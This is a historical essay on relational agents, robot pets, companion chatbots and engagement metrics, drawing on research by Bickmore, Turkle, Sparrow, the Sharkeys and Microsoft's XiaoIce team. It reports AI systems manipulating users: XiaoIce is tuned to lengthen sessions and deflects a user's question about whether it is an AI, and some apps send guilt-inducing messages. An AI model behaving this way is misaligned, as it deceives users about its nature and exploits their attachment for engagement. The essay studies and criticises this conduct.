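In his doctoral thesis, *Relational agents*, which Picard helped to supervise, Timothy Bickmore asked whether computers can do things that "actively draw people into relationships with them". His answer was the relational agent, a program designed to build and maintain a long-term social relationship with its user.

Bickmore and Picard (2005), in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, searched research on friendship, sales and psychotherapy for behaviour that a program could copy. They listed small talk, humour, empathy, talk about a shared past, and greetings that refer to the time since the last meeting. A program could also gradually confide in its user. Moon had shown that people responded by telling the computer more intimate things, and became more likely to buy something from it. Designers now had a procedure for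 encouraging users to confide in a program, as ELIZA's users had done unprompted.

REA, an earlier program by Bickmore and his colleagues, shows how such a procedure works. It was an animated estate agent that interviewed people about buying a house. Its planner kept three scores for each customer: how personal the conversation had become, how much REA and the customer knew about each other, and how like-minded they were. Each topic had a score for how threatening it was, and personal finance scored higher than the weather. If REA needed to ask about money before the customer was close enough, it made small talk first. In a test with 31 people, in which a hidden person operated REA, small talk made extroverts trust the character more and had no effect on introverts.

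Bickmore and Picard then ran a much longer trial, in which they asked 101 people to use an exercise program every day for a month. Some had an adviser with relational skills, and others had an equivalent adviser that kept to the task. Picard (2005) described the relational version in a lecture as a character that "deliberately tries to build a long-term social-emotional relationship with you". After four weeks, the people who used it respected, liked and trusted their adviser more than the other group did, and had a stronger wish to keep working with it.

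To measure bonds of this sort, the researchers used the Working Alliance Inventory, a psychotherapy questionnaire about how far therapist and patient trust each other as partners in reaching a goal. Patients who score highly tend to do better in treatment, for example by drinking less, so Bickmore and Picard had good reason to think that people would change their habits more with an adviser they trusted. But their summary of the relational adviser's advantages lists respect, liking, trust and the wish to continue, and does not mention exercise. The trial is good evidence that the techniques make people like a program for at least a month. It leaves open whether being liked made the program a better exercise adviser, which was the purpose of the bond.

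Bickmore and Picard discussed ethics explicitly only in a short passage at the end, but they had already answered some of Weizenbaum's objections by how they defined a relationship. They adopted a view from social psychology in which two people have a relationship when a change in one produces a change in the other. They wrote that nothing in this or any other theory they reviewed seemed to prevent a computer from eventually becoming a partner. That is true, but only because these theories describe how people behave and what they provide for each other. Weizenbaum objected that nobody was there to understand the user, and Bickmore and Picard's definition cannot address this because it leaves out understanding.

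They also conceded that computers cannot truly empathise, because they have no feelings, but cited Klein's experiment as evidence that a computer only has to appear empathetic, and give accurate feedback, to affect people much as real empathy would. This addresses an engineer's question about whether the technique works, but not a critic's objection that it works by misleading people.

Their best defence was that they had applied the method to exercise advice. Someone who signs up for an exercise adviser wants to exercise, so an adviser that wins their trust helps them do what they had already decided to do. They also thought that relational agents could help sick people who had nobody to support them. But they suggested, "for better or for worse", that the same techniques could help a salesperson, and REA had already used them on house buyers. Designers can learn from the method how to gain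 someone's trust, but it includes no rule for using that trust.

Bickmore and Picard treated evidence against sociable computers as a reason to develop them further. When Shechtman and Horowitz found that people hold back with a computer, Bickmore and Picard replied that the computer in that study had given few social cues and had hardly responded to people's attempts to be sociable. This is a fair point about method, but it also turns a finding about people's reserve into an argument for more sociable computers. They similarly compared Microsoft's failed paperclip to a colleague who barges in, ignores your annoyance and winks as he leaves, and concluded that such characters need better social skills.

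### Why builders heard criticism as a proposal

Philip Agre trained in MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s and later became a critic of the field. In a 1997 essay, *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, he tried to explain why AI researchers found criticism so hard to absorb in any form but their own. He recalled that he could hardly read philosophy and sociology at first, because he took every text to be a description of a mechanism. His colleagues judged ideas by whether someone could build a program from them. They did not know what a critic was proposing unless he offered an alternative program, and if he did, they discussed the program rather than the criticism.

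Weizenbaum warned that people confide in a program that reflects their words back to them, and that nobody should therefore use such a program as a therapist. Someone with the habits Agre described can put the observation to many uses but has no way to apply the prohibition.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had made a critique that builders could use more easily. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) she filmed pairs of people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The machine could register only a few events, such as a button press, and had to infer from these what its users were trying to do. The users took whatever it displayed next as a response to what they had just done. When the machine inferred wrongly, neither it nor the users could easily detect the error, and the misunderstanding grew.

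Suchman wanted designers to extend what a machine could detect, make its limits clear to users, and work around what it could not detect. Weizenbaum had already asked in 1967 for a machine's limits to be made clear. Picard's programme of teaching computers to recognise emotion fits the advice about detecting more. Following the advice about limits means drawing attention to a product's failings, which is less attractive work.

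Dourish complained in 2006 that reviewers in HCI judged studies of how people live and work by the list of "implications for design" at the end. Agre had described a similar habit in AI, which suggests that it belonged to more than one field.

Other researchers mostly adopted what the critics built and left the criticism behind, although Agre's argument implied that critics who built things should fare better than those who only wrote. Agre and his colleague David Chapman had written Pengi, a program that played a video game without planning its moves in advance, partly to show that AI relied too much on plans, but other researchers treated it as a new technique. In 1993 Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon argued that such programs were ordinary symbol-processing systems. Weizenbaum's program that explained its misunderstandings had little influence, while copies of his therapist program spread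 widely. Klein's objections appeared in the same thesis as his program, but Bickmore and Picard cited the program's effect.

Ben Shneiderman is the main exception. He objected to human-like software and offered a working alternative, direct manipulation, which nearly every personal computer came to use. Adopting his design also satisfied his objection, because a screen of files and folders gives the user nobody to talk to. Adopting Klein's program could not resolve his concern in the same way, because the program itself was what worried him.

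Shneiderman's alternative also did the same job as the designs he opposed, and often did it better. Such an alternative to a computer companion is much harder to design, because users want the company itself.

Agre's account does not explain everything, and Klein is the best evidence against it. He understood the philosophical criticism, quoted the French theorist Jean Baudrillard on simulation, had Turkle as a reader, and wrote that designers should sometimes not build such systems at all. He built one anyway, and so did others after him. The criticism had less influence afterwards because researchers could cite and build on an experimental result, but not a chapter of worries. Money mattered too, since companies that paid for advice on social interfaces wanted to know how to make them. Agre's explanation fits best where a critic and a builder had no shared training, as with Mumford and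 the early AI laboratories, and less well for people who had read both literatures.

### Manipulation as a fault in the design

More recently, HCI researchers have used the Stanford finding to criticize designers. *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek, 2024) examines "dark patterns", designs that steer people into doing things they would otherwise avoid, such as giving up their privacy. Earlier work had concentrated on shopping sites and cookie banners, while this paper looks at messages that address people as a friend or parent would, including phone notifications such as "I miss you".

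Alberts and colleagues surveyed 80 English-speaking smartphone users about times when they had disliked how an automated system spoke to them. Eleven participants then collected examples for a week, gave interviews and took part in workshops. The researchers identified four manipulative tactics. Some systems play on emotions, for instance by making users feel guilty. Others are pushy, fuss over users like a worried parent, or express disapproval in a passive-aggressive way. Participants also disliked messages that claimed to care about them when the company's interest was obvious.

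These four tactics depend on the tendency that Reeves and Nass described. A guilt-inducing notification works only if the reader partly responds as though someone's feelings could be hurt. Reeves and Nass had told designers to spare users the discomfort of offending a character, but some designers evidently learned that this discomfort was useful.

Like most HCI papers, this one offers design recommendations that builders can use. It goes further than the guidelines of the 1990s by describing duties designers owe to users, based on how people think they deserve to be treated. A duty not to exploit someone's guilt applies even when exploiting it raises sales.

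The study is small and cannot show how common the tactics are or how much they change what people do. It also began by asking for messages that people disliked. Users notice clumsy affection from an app and complain, as they did about the paperclip, but a program whose affection they enjoy would rarely turn up in such a collection, however much it influenced them.

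## Robot pets, toys and carers, 1996 to 2020

Bickmore's exercise adviser won people over by seeming to care about them. Toy makers had already found that they could also win people over with machines that seemed to need care. The Tamagotchi, launched by the Japanese company Bandai in November 1996, was a plastic egg with a creature on a tiny screen. The owner had to feed, clean and amuse the creature, and nurse it when it was sick, or it died. Parents took over during school hours, and according to *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (Turkle, 2007), beeping Tamagotchis became background noise at business meetings.

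Sherry Turkle, the MIT sociologist whom Klein had listed among his thesis readers, had taught courses on computers and society with Weizenbaum. In *Diary* (Turkle, 2006), she recalled wanting to reassure him when his book came out in 1976. ELIZA's users could see how simple the program was, and she thought they talked to it "as if" it were a person, much as they might write in a diary. Joshua Lederberg had suggested something similar that year. Turkle changed her mind after about ten years of watching people with robotic toys, and wondered whether she had underestimated ELIZA too.

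### Children who brought up a Furby

Turkle called these toys relational artifacts, meaning machines that present themselves as having feelings and needs. In a 2000 essay for Edge's *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?*, she had already described them as a new kind of object that was changing people's ideas about what relationships to have with a machine.

In one study, Sherry Turkle gave 30 schoolchildren a Furby to take home. A Furby is a furry, owl-like toy that at first speaks only "Furbish" and gradually switches to English. Its makers programmed the change, but most of the children were convinced that they had taught it English. When the toys began to break, most children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured". One nine-year-old said the toy was "a Furby kind of alive, not an animal kind of alive".

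Turkle thought the new toys were different from the dolls and teddy bears children had always loved. A child decides for herself that a teddy bear wants a hug, whereas a robotic doll cries or says "Hug me!" Turkle concluded that people become attached to what they look after, and called nurturance the "killer app" of bonding with computers. She also thought that eye contact, or a head that turns to follow someone across a room, pushes "Darwinian buttons", because people evolved when only living things did this.

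The Furby study does not prove this, because Turkle observed and interviewed children but did not compare them with children who took home an ordinary doll. Many children also want a torn teddy bear mended rather than replaced. Turkle's work with a robot called Cog came closer to an experiment.

In 2001 Turkle and her colleagues introduced 30 children aged 5 to 13 to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT's AI laboratory. One of its arms was broken, and the children tried to make it comfortable and wanted to sing and dance to cheer it up. Brian Scassellati, Cog's main developer, then showed each child how it tracked eyes, followed movement and imitated people. After half an hour, he had reduced the robot to a long list of instructions scrolling up a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for its attention again.

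Critics since Weizenbaum had asked designers to tell users they were dealing with a machine and show them how it worked. Scassellati did both, more thoroughly than any company would, and the children's behaviour hardly changed. But Turkle reported what the children did and did not measure their beliefs before and after. Brenda Laurel, who had pointed out that children know Cinderella is a character, might have said that they were simply going back to a good game. Either way, explaining how a robot works does not seem to be enough to stop a child from growing fond of it.

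### Ruth, Jonathan and Andy

Turkle also took robots into nursing homes in Massachusetts. One was Paro, a Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal, which responds to touch and turns towards voices. A 72-year-old woman, whom Turkle calls Ruth, was depressed because her son had broken off contact. She decided that the seal was depressed too, stroked it and told it, "Yes, you're sad, aren't you." Jonathan, who was 74, had a robotic baby doll and wished it were cleverer, because he would rather discuss his problems with a robot than with a person who might criticise him. Andy, also 74, thought his doll's eyes looked a little like his ex-wife's, and he liked seeing it when he woke up.

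Turkle did not deny that Ruth seemed to feel better, but she pointed out that Paro had understood nothing, and asked whether an attachment based on the fiction that a machine cares can be good for people. She also admitted that the cases were ambiguous. Discover's *The Turkle Test* quotes her as writing that one could watch old people telling robots their stories and "feel positive", or feel that something was amiss.

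Staff and relatives liked Paro, a robot seal. Turkle noticed that many families found it easier to leave a parent playing with a robot than staring at a wall or a television. Kenneth Colby had argued that a mediocre program was better than a monthly appointment, and the same argument applies to giving a lonely old person a robot. According to *Relational artifacts*, notes on one of her seminars, Turkle refused on principle to say whether a robot was better than loneliness, and challenged the assumptions behind the question.

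That is a reasonable position for someone who sets budgets for care homes, but it is little help to a nurse who has no extra staff that afternoon. Richard, a former colleague of Turkle's whom a car accident had left severely disabled, gave Turkle a more direct answer. Some of his carers had hurt him on purpose, and one had dragged him by his tubes. He said that a robot would never do that, but he still preferred the woman who did it, because she had a story and he could find out about it.

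### How the roboticists replied

The builders and critics knew each other well. Scassellati and Cynthia Breazeal both worked on Turkle's study. Breazeal had led the design of Kismet, a robotic head that responded to people roughly as a two-year-old might. When she finished her doctorate, Kismet had to stay in the laboratory that had paid for it, and she told Turkle that she felt a sharp sense of loss. She had experienced what worried Turkle, and she went on to found a company that sold a social robot for the home.

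Breazeal and several colleagues (2019) later made the case for social robots. They argued that people feel close to someone who seems responsive, and that a robot can seem responsive by making eye contact and mirroring expressions at the right moment. Turkle thought this behavior pushed people's buttons, but they treated it as a skill that helps robots meet older people's social needs. They also cited studies in which older people found robots helpful and entertaining, and talked more to one another when a robot was present. Cory Kidd, lead author of one of those studies, had worked on Turkle's nursing-home research.

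The last finding is a good answer to part of the criticism. If a robotic seal gives residents something to talk about, it brings people together, as Turkle herself had noticed. But the finding does not answer her question about Ruth, who was alone with the seal.

Researchers who design robots for young children later cited Turkle's work when they discussed ethics. They asked whether anyone should create relationships between children and robots, and if so which kinds, but they continued to build the robots.

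### From the Tamagotchi to the chatbot

In 2026 Turkle published *Artificial Intimacy*, a book about chatbots. According to MIT STS's summary, she argues that people who talk to chatbots as friends or therapists begin to think that "pretend empathy is empathy enough". She told Hayes, "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver" (*Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, 2026). *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026) reports that she interviewed parents whose children were convinced that a person was inside the phone or computer.

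In an interview about the book (Laine Perfas, 2026, *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*), Turkle traced chatbots back to Tamagotchis, Furbies, AIBOs and Paros. She said, "Using the first person is the original sin of chatbots", because there is no "I" there. Ben Shneiderman had been asking designers to avoid the word "I" since the 1980s.

Her own fieldwork suggests that removing the first person from chatbots would not be enough. People grew attached to Paro, which makes seal noises, and to the Tamagotchi, which beeps, although neither ever says "I". If people love what they nurture, a company could remove the first person from a chatbot and still have it ask users to look after it. Her evidence supports a broader request, that designers should not make a machine appear to have needs in order to make people care about it. Few critics have put that to designers as a rule.

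### Is a robot dog a deception?

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, thought that the makers of robot pets were doing something wrong even if their customers were happy. His paper *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) concentrated on AIBO, a plastic robot dog from Sony that could walk, chase a ball, respond to its name and display six "emotions". Sony had sold about 90,000. In its promotional material, the company insisted that AIBO was not a toy but a "true companion with real emotions and instincts" and a "friend for life".

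Sparrow began with why real pets are good for people. A dog has experiences and needs, so its owner can share experiences with it and be kind to it or neglect it. A robot has no experiences or needs. People may still feel affection for a robot, but he argued that they could feel the kind they have for a dog only if they believed, at some level, that the robot loved them back. That belief is false, and he thought people have a weak duty to see the world as it is. He concluded that designers act wrongly if they intend or can foresee the mistake, but not if they sell the same robot as an amusing gadget.

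He supported this with a thought experiment in which a nursing home connects its residents to a virtual-reality machine. In the simulation they go to parties and ski downhill, while they actually lie in a drab room with almost no visitors. Few people would call this a satisfactory response to loneliness, even if the residents agreed to it.

The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is the claim that owners hold a false belief. He accepted that most owners consciously know that AIBO is a robot, and inferred that those who love it anyway must be mistaken subconsciously. It is hard to see what an owner could say to disprove this. The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* describes an owner who felt too guilty to sell her AIBO, Lila, when a buyer came with $850. She said, "Intellectually, you realize they don't have feelings", but she felt protective of it. People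 also cry over characters in novels without believing the characters are real. Sparrow's argument is stronger without the claim about subconscious belief, if it rests on his other point that someone may spend years giving attention to something that can give none back.

The nursing-home example is also more extreme than most uses of a robot pet, since a resident who strokes a robot seal for a quarter of an hour still knows where she is. It applies better to a home that buys seals and cuts its staff. Sparrow thought loneliness in old age came largely from the way society was organised, and that responding with gadgets was perverse. *In the hands of machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006), written with the aged care consultant Linda Sparrow, proposed a practical test, that older people should take part in deliberating about whether and how to use robots in their care.

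Sony discontinued AIBO in 2006. Its owners' devotion did not keep it on the market, perhaps because Sony made most of its money on AIBO from the initial sale and little more from owners who stayed attached to the robot.

### Deception without a deceiver

Other philosophers objected that nobody was being deceived. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper argued in 2017 that deception means creating a false belief on purpose, and that Paro's makers had never tried to convince anyone it was a real seal. They thought even deliberate deception was wrong only when the deceiver used it to serve their own interests.

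Amanda and Noel Sharkey, computer scientists at Sheffield, argued in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021) that a robot can deceive people even if its designer didn't intend it to. They pointed out that moths and butterflies deceive predators without intending anything. They also described people with dementia whose carers had given them ordinary baby dolls. Many came to believe that the doll was a real baby, and some gave up their own beds so that it could sleep, though the manufacturer had only meant to make a toy. If a robot leads someone to believe that it loves them, the Sharkeys argued, that person has a false belief whatever the designer intended, and a designer who should have foreseen it bears some of the responsibility.

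Unlike Sparrow, they thought deception was wrong only when it did harm. They accepted that Paro could improve people's well-being, but they worried about babies who fail to attach to their parents, children who never learn the give and take of friendship, and relatives who visit less because they think the robot is company enough. They also feared that companies would use a child's affection for a toy to sell the child things.

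This version of the argument depends on evidence, and the Sharkeys admitted that they had little. They cited Romanian orphanages and Harry Harlow's experiments on monkeys raised with only wire or cloth "mothers". These show what happens to infants with no living carer, a very different situation from having a robot toy in a family home. The Sharkeys explained that no ethics committee would let researchers leave children with only robots for company.

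The Sharkeys wanted to put the burden of proof on makers of robots that look after babies, young children or vulnerable old people, just as drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. Such uses would be illegal by default until the maker produced convincing evidence of benefit. The Sharkeys rejected a less demanding proposal from the robotics researcher Matthias Scheutz, that the law should make robots keep reminding people that they are machines. They doubted that this would stop anyone from becoming attached, and thought it might take away the comfort that some patients get from a robot pet.

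### What the Paro trials found

Something like the Sharkeys' evidence exists for one robot, Paro. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest trial, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Residents in nine homes had 15 minutes alone with Paro three times a week for ten weeks. Residents in ten homes had the same sessions with Paro's robotic features switched off, and those in the other nine received their usual care.

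The study compared a working Paro, a robot seal, with a switched-off one and with usual care, which separated the effect of a robot that seems alive from the effect of holding something soft. The researchers coded video recordings of the residents and compared the groups using effect sizes, where 0.2 is small and 0.6 is medium. Residents looked at the working seal considerably more than at the switched-off one (0.61) and talked to it somewhat more (0.29). The working seal produced slightly more pleasure (0.20) and slightly less agitation (0.12) than usual care, but it did not differ significantly from the switched-off seal on mood or agitation. Staff ratings of each resident's agitation over the previous two weeks did not differ between any of the groups, so any calming effect may not have lasted much beyond the sessions.

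Judging by these results, a care home could get much of the benefit from a large plush toy. This weakens the roboticists' case that robots help because they are responsive. The Sharkeys' worry about false beliefs still applies, since people with dementia form them about ordinary dolls too.

Researchers who have pooled the trials do not quite agree. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*, reviewed 15 studies with 705 participants. They found that robots reduced agitation (by 0.36 on a similar scale) and anxiety, but did not significantly affect depression, quality of life or neuropsychiatric symptoms. The anxiety result came from two studies with 102 people.

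Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, covered 34 trials and 2,476 people, including children, and found nearly the opposite. Only neuropsychiatric symptoms improved significantly, and that result disappeared in five of six checks that each left out one trial. Their estimate for agitation, 0.32, was close to that of Fan and colleagues, but they used a more cautious method, and with four trials they could not rule out no effect. They concluded that the evidence did not yet support routine use and that robots should add to human care, not replace it.

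Robots may help a little with agitation, but nobody has shown much more than that. In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, researchers gave 85 people with dementia either one or three sessions a week with the robot, with little help from staff. The residents' symptoms did not improve significantly, but the burden on carers fell in the group with three sessions. That is a worthwhile benefit, and it fits Turkle's observation that the people around the patient are glad of the robot.

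The trials barely tested the critics' main predictions. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a review of assistive devices, counted seven Paro studies with significant effects on well-being, and thirteen that looked at whether the robot reduced problems. Kim and Jeon pooled seven outcomes, ranging from pain to cognitive function, but none measured how often relatives visited. Turkle and the Sharkeys both suspected that families would visit less often, or leave sooner, once a parent had a robot. A care home with a visitors' book could check this at almost no cost. The people in the Australian trial were also severely impaired, scoring about 7 out of 30 on average on a cognitive test, while Sparrow had written about lonely old people who knew what they were buying.

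### Critics inside the project

From 2006 to 2010 the European Commission funded Companions, a research project in which universities and companies developed conversational programs meant to stay with one user for years. Yorick Wilks, a computer scientist at Sheffield, led the project. One prototype, the Senior Companion, talked to older people about their photographs and remembered what they said about the people pictured.

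Wilks invited critics to discuss artificial companions while his colleagues were still building them. The book he edited, *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* (2010), includes chapters by Turkle, the Sharkeys and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argued that people should regard robots as property and never as friends. It also includes one by David Levy, who expected people to fall in love with robots and welcomed the prospect. Wilks suggested modelling artificial companions on a Victorian lady's paid companion, who was discreet, cheerful and well informed, and kept her emotions under control.

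Weizenbaum's critics and supporters had never had a discussion like this. Wilks's model gave builders a goal, a companion that stays pleasant without professing love. But the contributors had no say over what anyone built, and none of the project's prototypes became a widely used product. The companion chatbots that did reach the public came from other companies, which had no reason to know the book existed.

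### Principles that nobody had to follow

In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds much of Britain's university engineering, brought together a group that drafted five principles of robotics. The group included Bryson and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, another contributor to Wilks's book. According to the fourth principle, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and their machine nature should be transparent.

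The drafters accepted in their notes that robots might give people comfort and a form of companionship, but they wanted users to be able to find out what the machine really was. Nine years earlier, Scassellati had shown 30 children what a robot really was, with little effect. A company could also get around the wording by saying that it had never meant to deceive anybody. Sorell, who had helped to draft the principles, was among those who later argued that deception required intent.

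In 2016 the British Standards Institution published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. Engineers already list the ways a machine might crush or burn someone, estimate each risk and reduce it. BS 8611 applies the same method to ethical hazards, including addiction to robots and deception. This is a sensible way to put the critics' concerns into a form that engineers use. But the standard is guidance, so a maker cannot obtain a certificate for following it and faces no penalty for ignoring it.

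Neither document required companies to report what they did. It is hard to find evidence that either one led any maker of a robot companion to change a product, and there is some evidence that makers carried on as before. The Sharkeys mention Cozmo, a small toy robot that an American company put on sale in 2016. Its publicity said it had "real emotions", the phrase Sony had used for AIBO some fifteen years earlier. When Sony brought out a new version of its robot dog in 2018, nearly two decades after Turkle began warning people about nurturance, it advertised the joy of nurturing a companion and sold the dog with a subscription.

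The Sharkeys hoped that a quality mark might do better, with an independent body testing robots against a list of principles. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics had run a pilot but had not released its report when the Sharkeys wrote. A quality mark works if buyers look for it. Care homes might do so, but a child who wants a Furby seems less likely to.

### Two talking dolls

In 2015 the American toy company Mattel announced Hello Barbie, a doll that could hold a conversation. A child pressed the doll's belt buckle and spoke, and the doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to ToyTalk, a company whose software chose a reply from about 8,000 lines its writers had prepared. The doll asked about the child's life and referred to the answers later. The Sharkeys cite the doll as an example of a toy that children might take for a friend and confide in, without knowing who else would hear.

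The Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, an American advocacy group, ran a petition against Hello Barbie under the slogan "Hell No Barbie". It objected that Mattel would record children's private conversations, and that a doll with a script would damage children's play and exploit their affection. Mattel and ToyTalk could answer the first objection by pointing out that the doll recorded only while the child held the button, and that parents had to consent and could listen to the recordings and delete them. The companies did not need to answer the second objection, and the doll went on sale in November 2015.

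My Friend Cayla, a doll from Genesis Toys, also answered children's questions using speech recognition over the internet. In December 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council reported that anyone nearby with a phone could connect to the doll over Bluetooth without a password, then listen to the child or speak through the doll. The council also found that Cayla had ready-made lines praising Disney films. Consumer groups complained to regulators in Europe and the United States.

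In Germany, Stefan Hessel, a law student at Saarland University, noticed that the country's telecommunications law prohibited transmitters disguised as everyday objects if they were suited to secret eavesdropping. In February 2017 the Federal Network Agency, which enforces that law, agreed with him that Cayla was such a device. It banned the doll from sale and told parents who owned one to destroy it, a result few critics of companion products have matched.

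John Danaher's account of robot deception helps to explain why the campaign against one doll succeeded and the campaign against the other did not. *Robot Betrayal* distinguishes "superficial state deception", in which a robot appears to have a feeling or ability that it lacks, as when a doll seems to like a child, from "hidden state deception", in which a robot conceals an ability that it has, as when a doll hides an open microphone. Danaher thinks that only the second kind is a betrayal. Turkle, Sparrow and the Sharkeys had spent years objecting mainly to the false appearance of feeling.

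German law happened to cover concealed microphones. The agency needed only to establish that Cayla looked like a toy, contained a microphone and could transmit without anyone noticing, which an engineer could check in an afternoon. It did not have to show that a child had been harmed or what Genesis Toys had intended. Statutes already protected privacy, regulators had the power to act, and consumer groups knew how to complain to them.

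Toy-safety rules covered hazards such as small parts and toxic paint. Campaigners who objected to a child's attachment to a toy had no agency responsible for the issue and no law against designing toys to win a child's love. Even with such a law, a regulator would have needed evidence of harm that the Sharkeys said researchers could not ethically collect, and a way to distinguish a child's affection for a talking doll from her affection for a silent one.

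The ban therefore did not restrict the doll's conversations. A manufacturer who secured the Bluetooth connection and made the microphone obvious could probably have sold a doll with the same personality in Germany.

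## Companion products and engagement metrics, 2014 to 2025

Unlike Sony's original AIBO, a companion chatbot can keep earning money from a user who stays attached to it. It runs on its maker's computers, so the company can log every message, see who comes back, and charge by the month or show advertisements for as long as someone keeps talking. In the 2010s companies began to measure how long people talked to chatbots and to use the results to decide how the chatbots should behave.

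### Conversation turns per session

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a chatbot for Chinese messaging apps, on 29 May 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes it as an AI companion designed for people to form lasting emotional connections with, and reports 660 million users in five countries by July 2018.

Microsoft's XiaoIce team needed a way to measure the chatbot's success. A booking system can be judged by whether it books the flight, but a social chat has no such test. The team chose conversation turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns a user and the chatbot exchange in one sitting. Someone who has three sessions of 10, 20 and 39 turns has a CPS of 23. "The larger the CPS is, the better engaged the social chatbot is," the team wrote.

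The engineers then tuned the system to raise CPS. They treated conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential choices. At each turn the software chose a reply or a "skill", such as telling a story or recommending a song, based on the conversation so far. The user's response supplied a reward, and the best strategy was the one with the highest expected CPS. In practice the engineers worked by trial and error, keeping what retained users and releasing a new skill nearly every week. One module estimated the user's mood and chose whether to listen or, if the conversation had stalled, to change the subject. A skill called "Comforting Me for 33 Days" started when the software detected extremely negative feelings, and it had run in over 50 million sessions.

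They also searched the conversations of millions of people to design XiaoIce's personality. They found that most of those who did not swear or bully were young women, and made XiaoIce an affectionate 18-year-old girl with a sense of humour.

The first version of Microsoft's XiaoIce averaged 5 turns per session. The average reached 23 by 2016 and stayed there. Assistants such as Siri averaged between 1 and 3, and human conversations in Microsoft's user study averaged 9.

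Zhou and colleagues knew that a stock line such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen a conversation, much as PLEASE GO ON did for ELIZA, and that people soon tire of it. So they averaged CPS over one to six months, and they kept skills that finished a task quickly even though these shortened sessions. These choices protected against such tricks, but not against a chatbot that people return to for months because they have become dependent on it, since that also raises the long-run average.

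*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), also by XiaoIce's makers, lists the longest single sessions in three countries as evidence of the chatbot's value in people's daily lives. The Chinese record was 29 hours and 33 minutes, or 7,151 turns. A session that long might also be a health concern, and the engineers evidently had some doubts, because they added a real but mild safeguard, a 30-minute timeout "for the sake of the user's health".

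Their published sample conversations also show XiaoIce sidestepping the request for disclosure. On first meeting XiaoIce, a user asks whether it is human. It replies, "Well, you'll know it after chatting with me more." When he asks whether it is an AI chatbot, it answers, "So what? I won't be indifferent to you". XiaoIce uses his questions to encourage him to keep talking. In 2018 Microsoft published ten guidelines for responsible bots, including one on being open about their use. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) reports that some of the ten grew out of trouble with earlier chatbots, and that a longer conversation is typically considered better in XiaoIce.

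The worst of that trouble was Tay, which Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew after sixteen hours because internet trolls had got it to produce racist and sexual remarks. For its successor, Zo, Microsoft monitored conversations in near real time and built an index of more than 100,000 trigger words and phrases. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) studied the complete logs of 2,000 of Zo's users, partly to find out how to increase engagement. To explain what had attracted people to the earliest virtual companions, they retold the story of the woman who asked Weizenbaum to leave the room, which he had told as a warning. They and XiaoIce's makers both cited his 1966 paper as the beginning of their field.

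### Twenty minutes with a socialbot

Amazon pursued the same goal through the Alexa Prize, a $2.5 million university competition announced in September 2016. It selected sixteen teams to build "socialbots", programs for its voice assistant Alexa that could hold a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes. Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Conversational AI* that they had decided against a Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for human, because users knew they were talking to a machine and the aim was to have good conversations that "kept users engaged as long as possible".

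At first, no team came close to the Alexa Prize target. Half of all conversations in the 2017 semi-finals lasted less than 1 minute 35 seconds. The winning team, from the University of Washington, averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds in the final and shared $500,000, according to Amazon Science. Amazon's *University of Washington students win inaugural Alexa Prize* measured the field's progress from Weizenbaum's ELIZA.

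Under Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* for the fifth competition, in 2022 and 2023, each chosen university received $250,000, intended to support two full-time students and a month of their adviser's salary. Applicants had to explain how they would make the experience engaging and how they wanted users to feel at the end. Amazon would judge the applications on scientific contribution, technical merit, novelty and the team's ability to carry out its plan. The first team whose program met the 20-minute standard, with a score of at least 4 out of 5, would also win $1 million for its university. Amazon Science reports that no team did.

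In *Advancing Open Domain Dialog*, Johnston, Flagg and colleagues (2023) described wanting a program like "a trusted friend". They complained that the large language models of the time, despite their abilities, did not take the initiative to draw users out and keep them talking.

The competition probably did its users no harm. The rules barred programs from asking for personal data, the suggested subjects were things like sport and films, and few people grow attached in 95 seconds. It matters here because it shows what a doctoral student could get paid to work on. Amazon supplied grants, free computing and an audience of millions to anyone who wanted to make a conversation last. A student could have proposed in the same application to study whether longer conversations left people better off, but that work would not have counted toward any of the four criteria. Ram and colleagues found that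 work on the conversational experience took the least effort and produced the largest gains, while teams that concentrated on the science and neglected the experience did not rank highest.

### Google keeps its chatbots in the laboratory

Google had a better chatbot than any of these and did not release it. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, which the engineer Daniel De Freitas had begun as a side project. He developed it further with Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the neural network design behind today's language models. Google demonstrated its successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. According to later press accounts, the two men pressed for a public release, and managers replied that the program did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. In a 2022 paper on LaMDA, Google's researchers also warned that people might ascribe a personality to such a system, and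 that someone could exploit this tendency to deceive or manipulate them.

Google's delay counts against the idea that companies always build products that profit from attachment. Google had the technology and a warning much like Weizenbaum's, and it kept the product from the public for about three years. But its managers seem to have worried mostly about offensive or false answers and damage to the company's reputation, as Microsoft had after Tay, and less about attachment.

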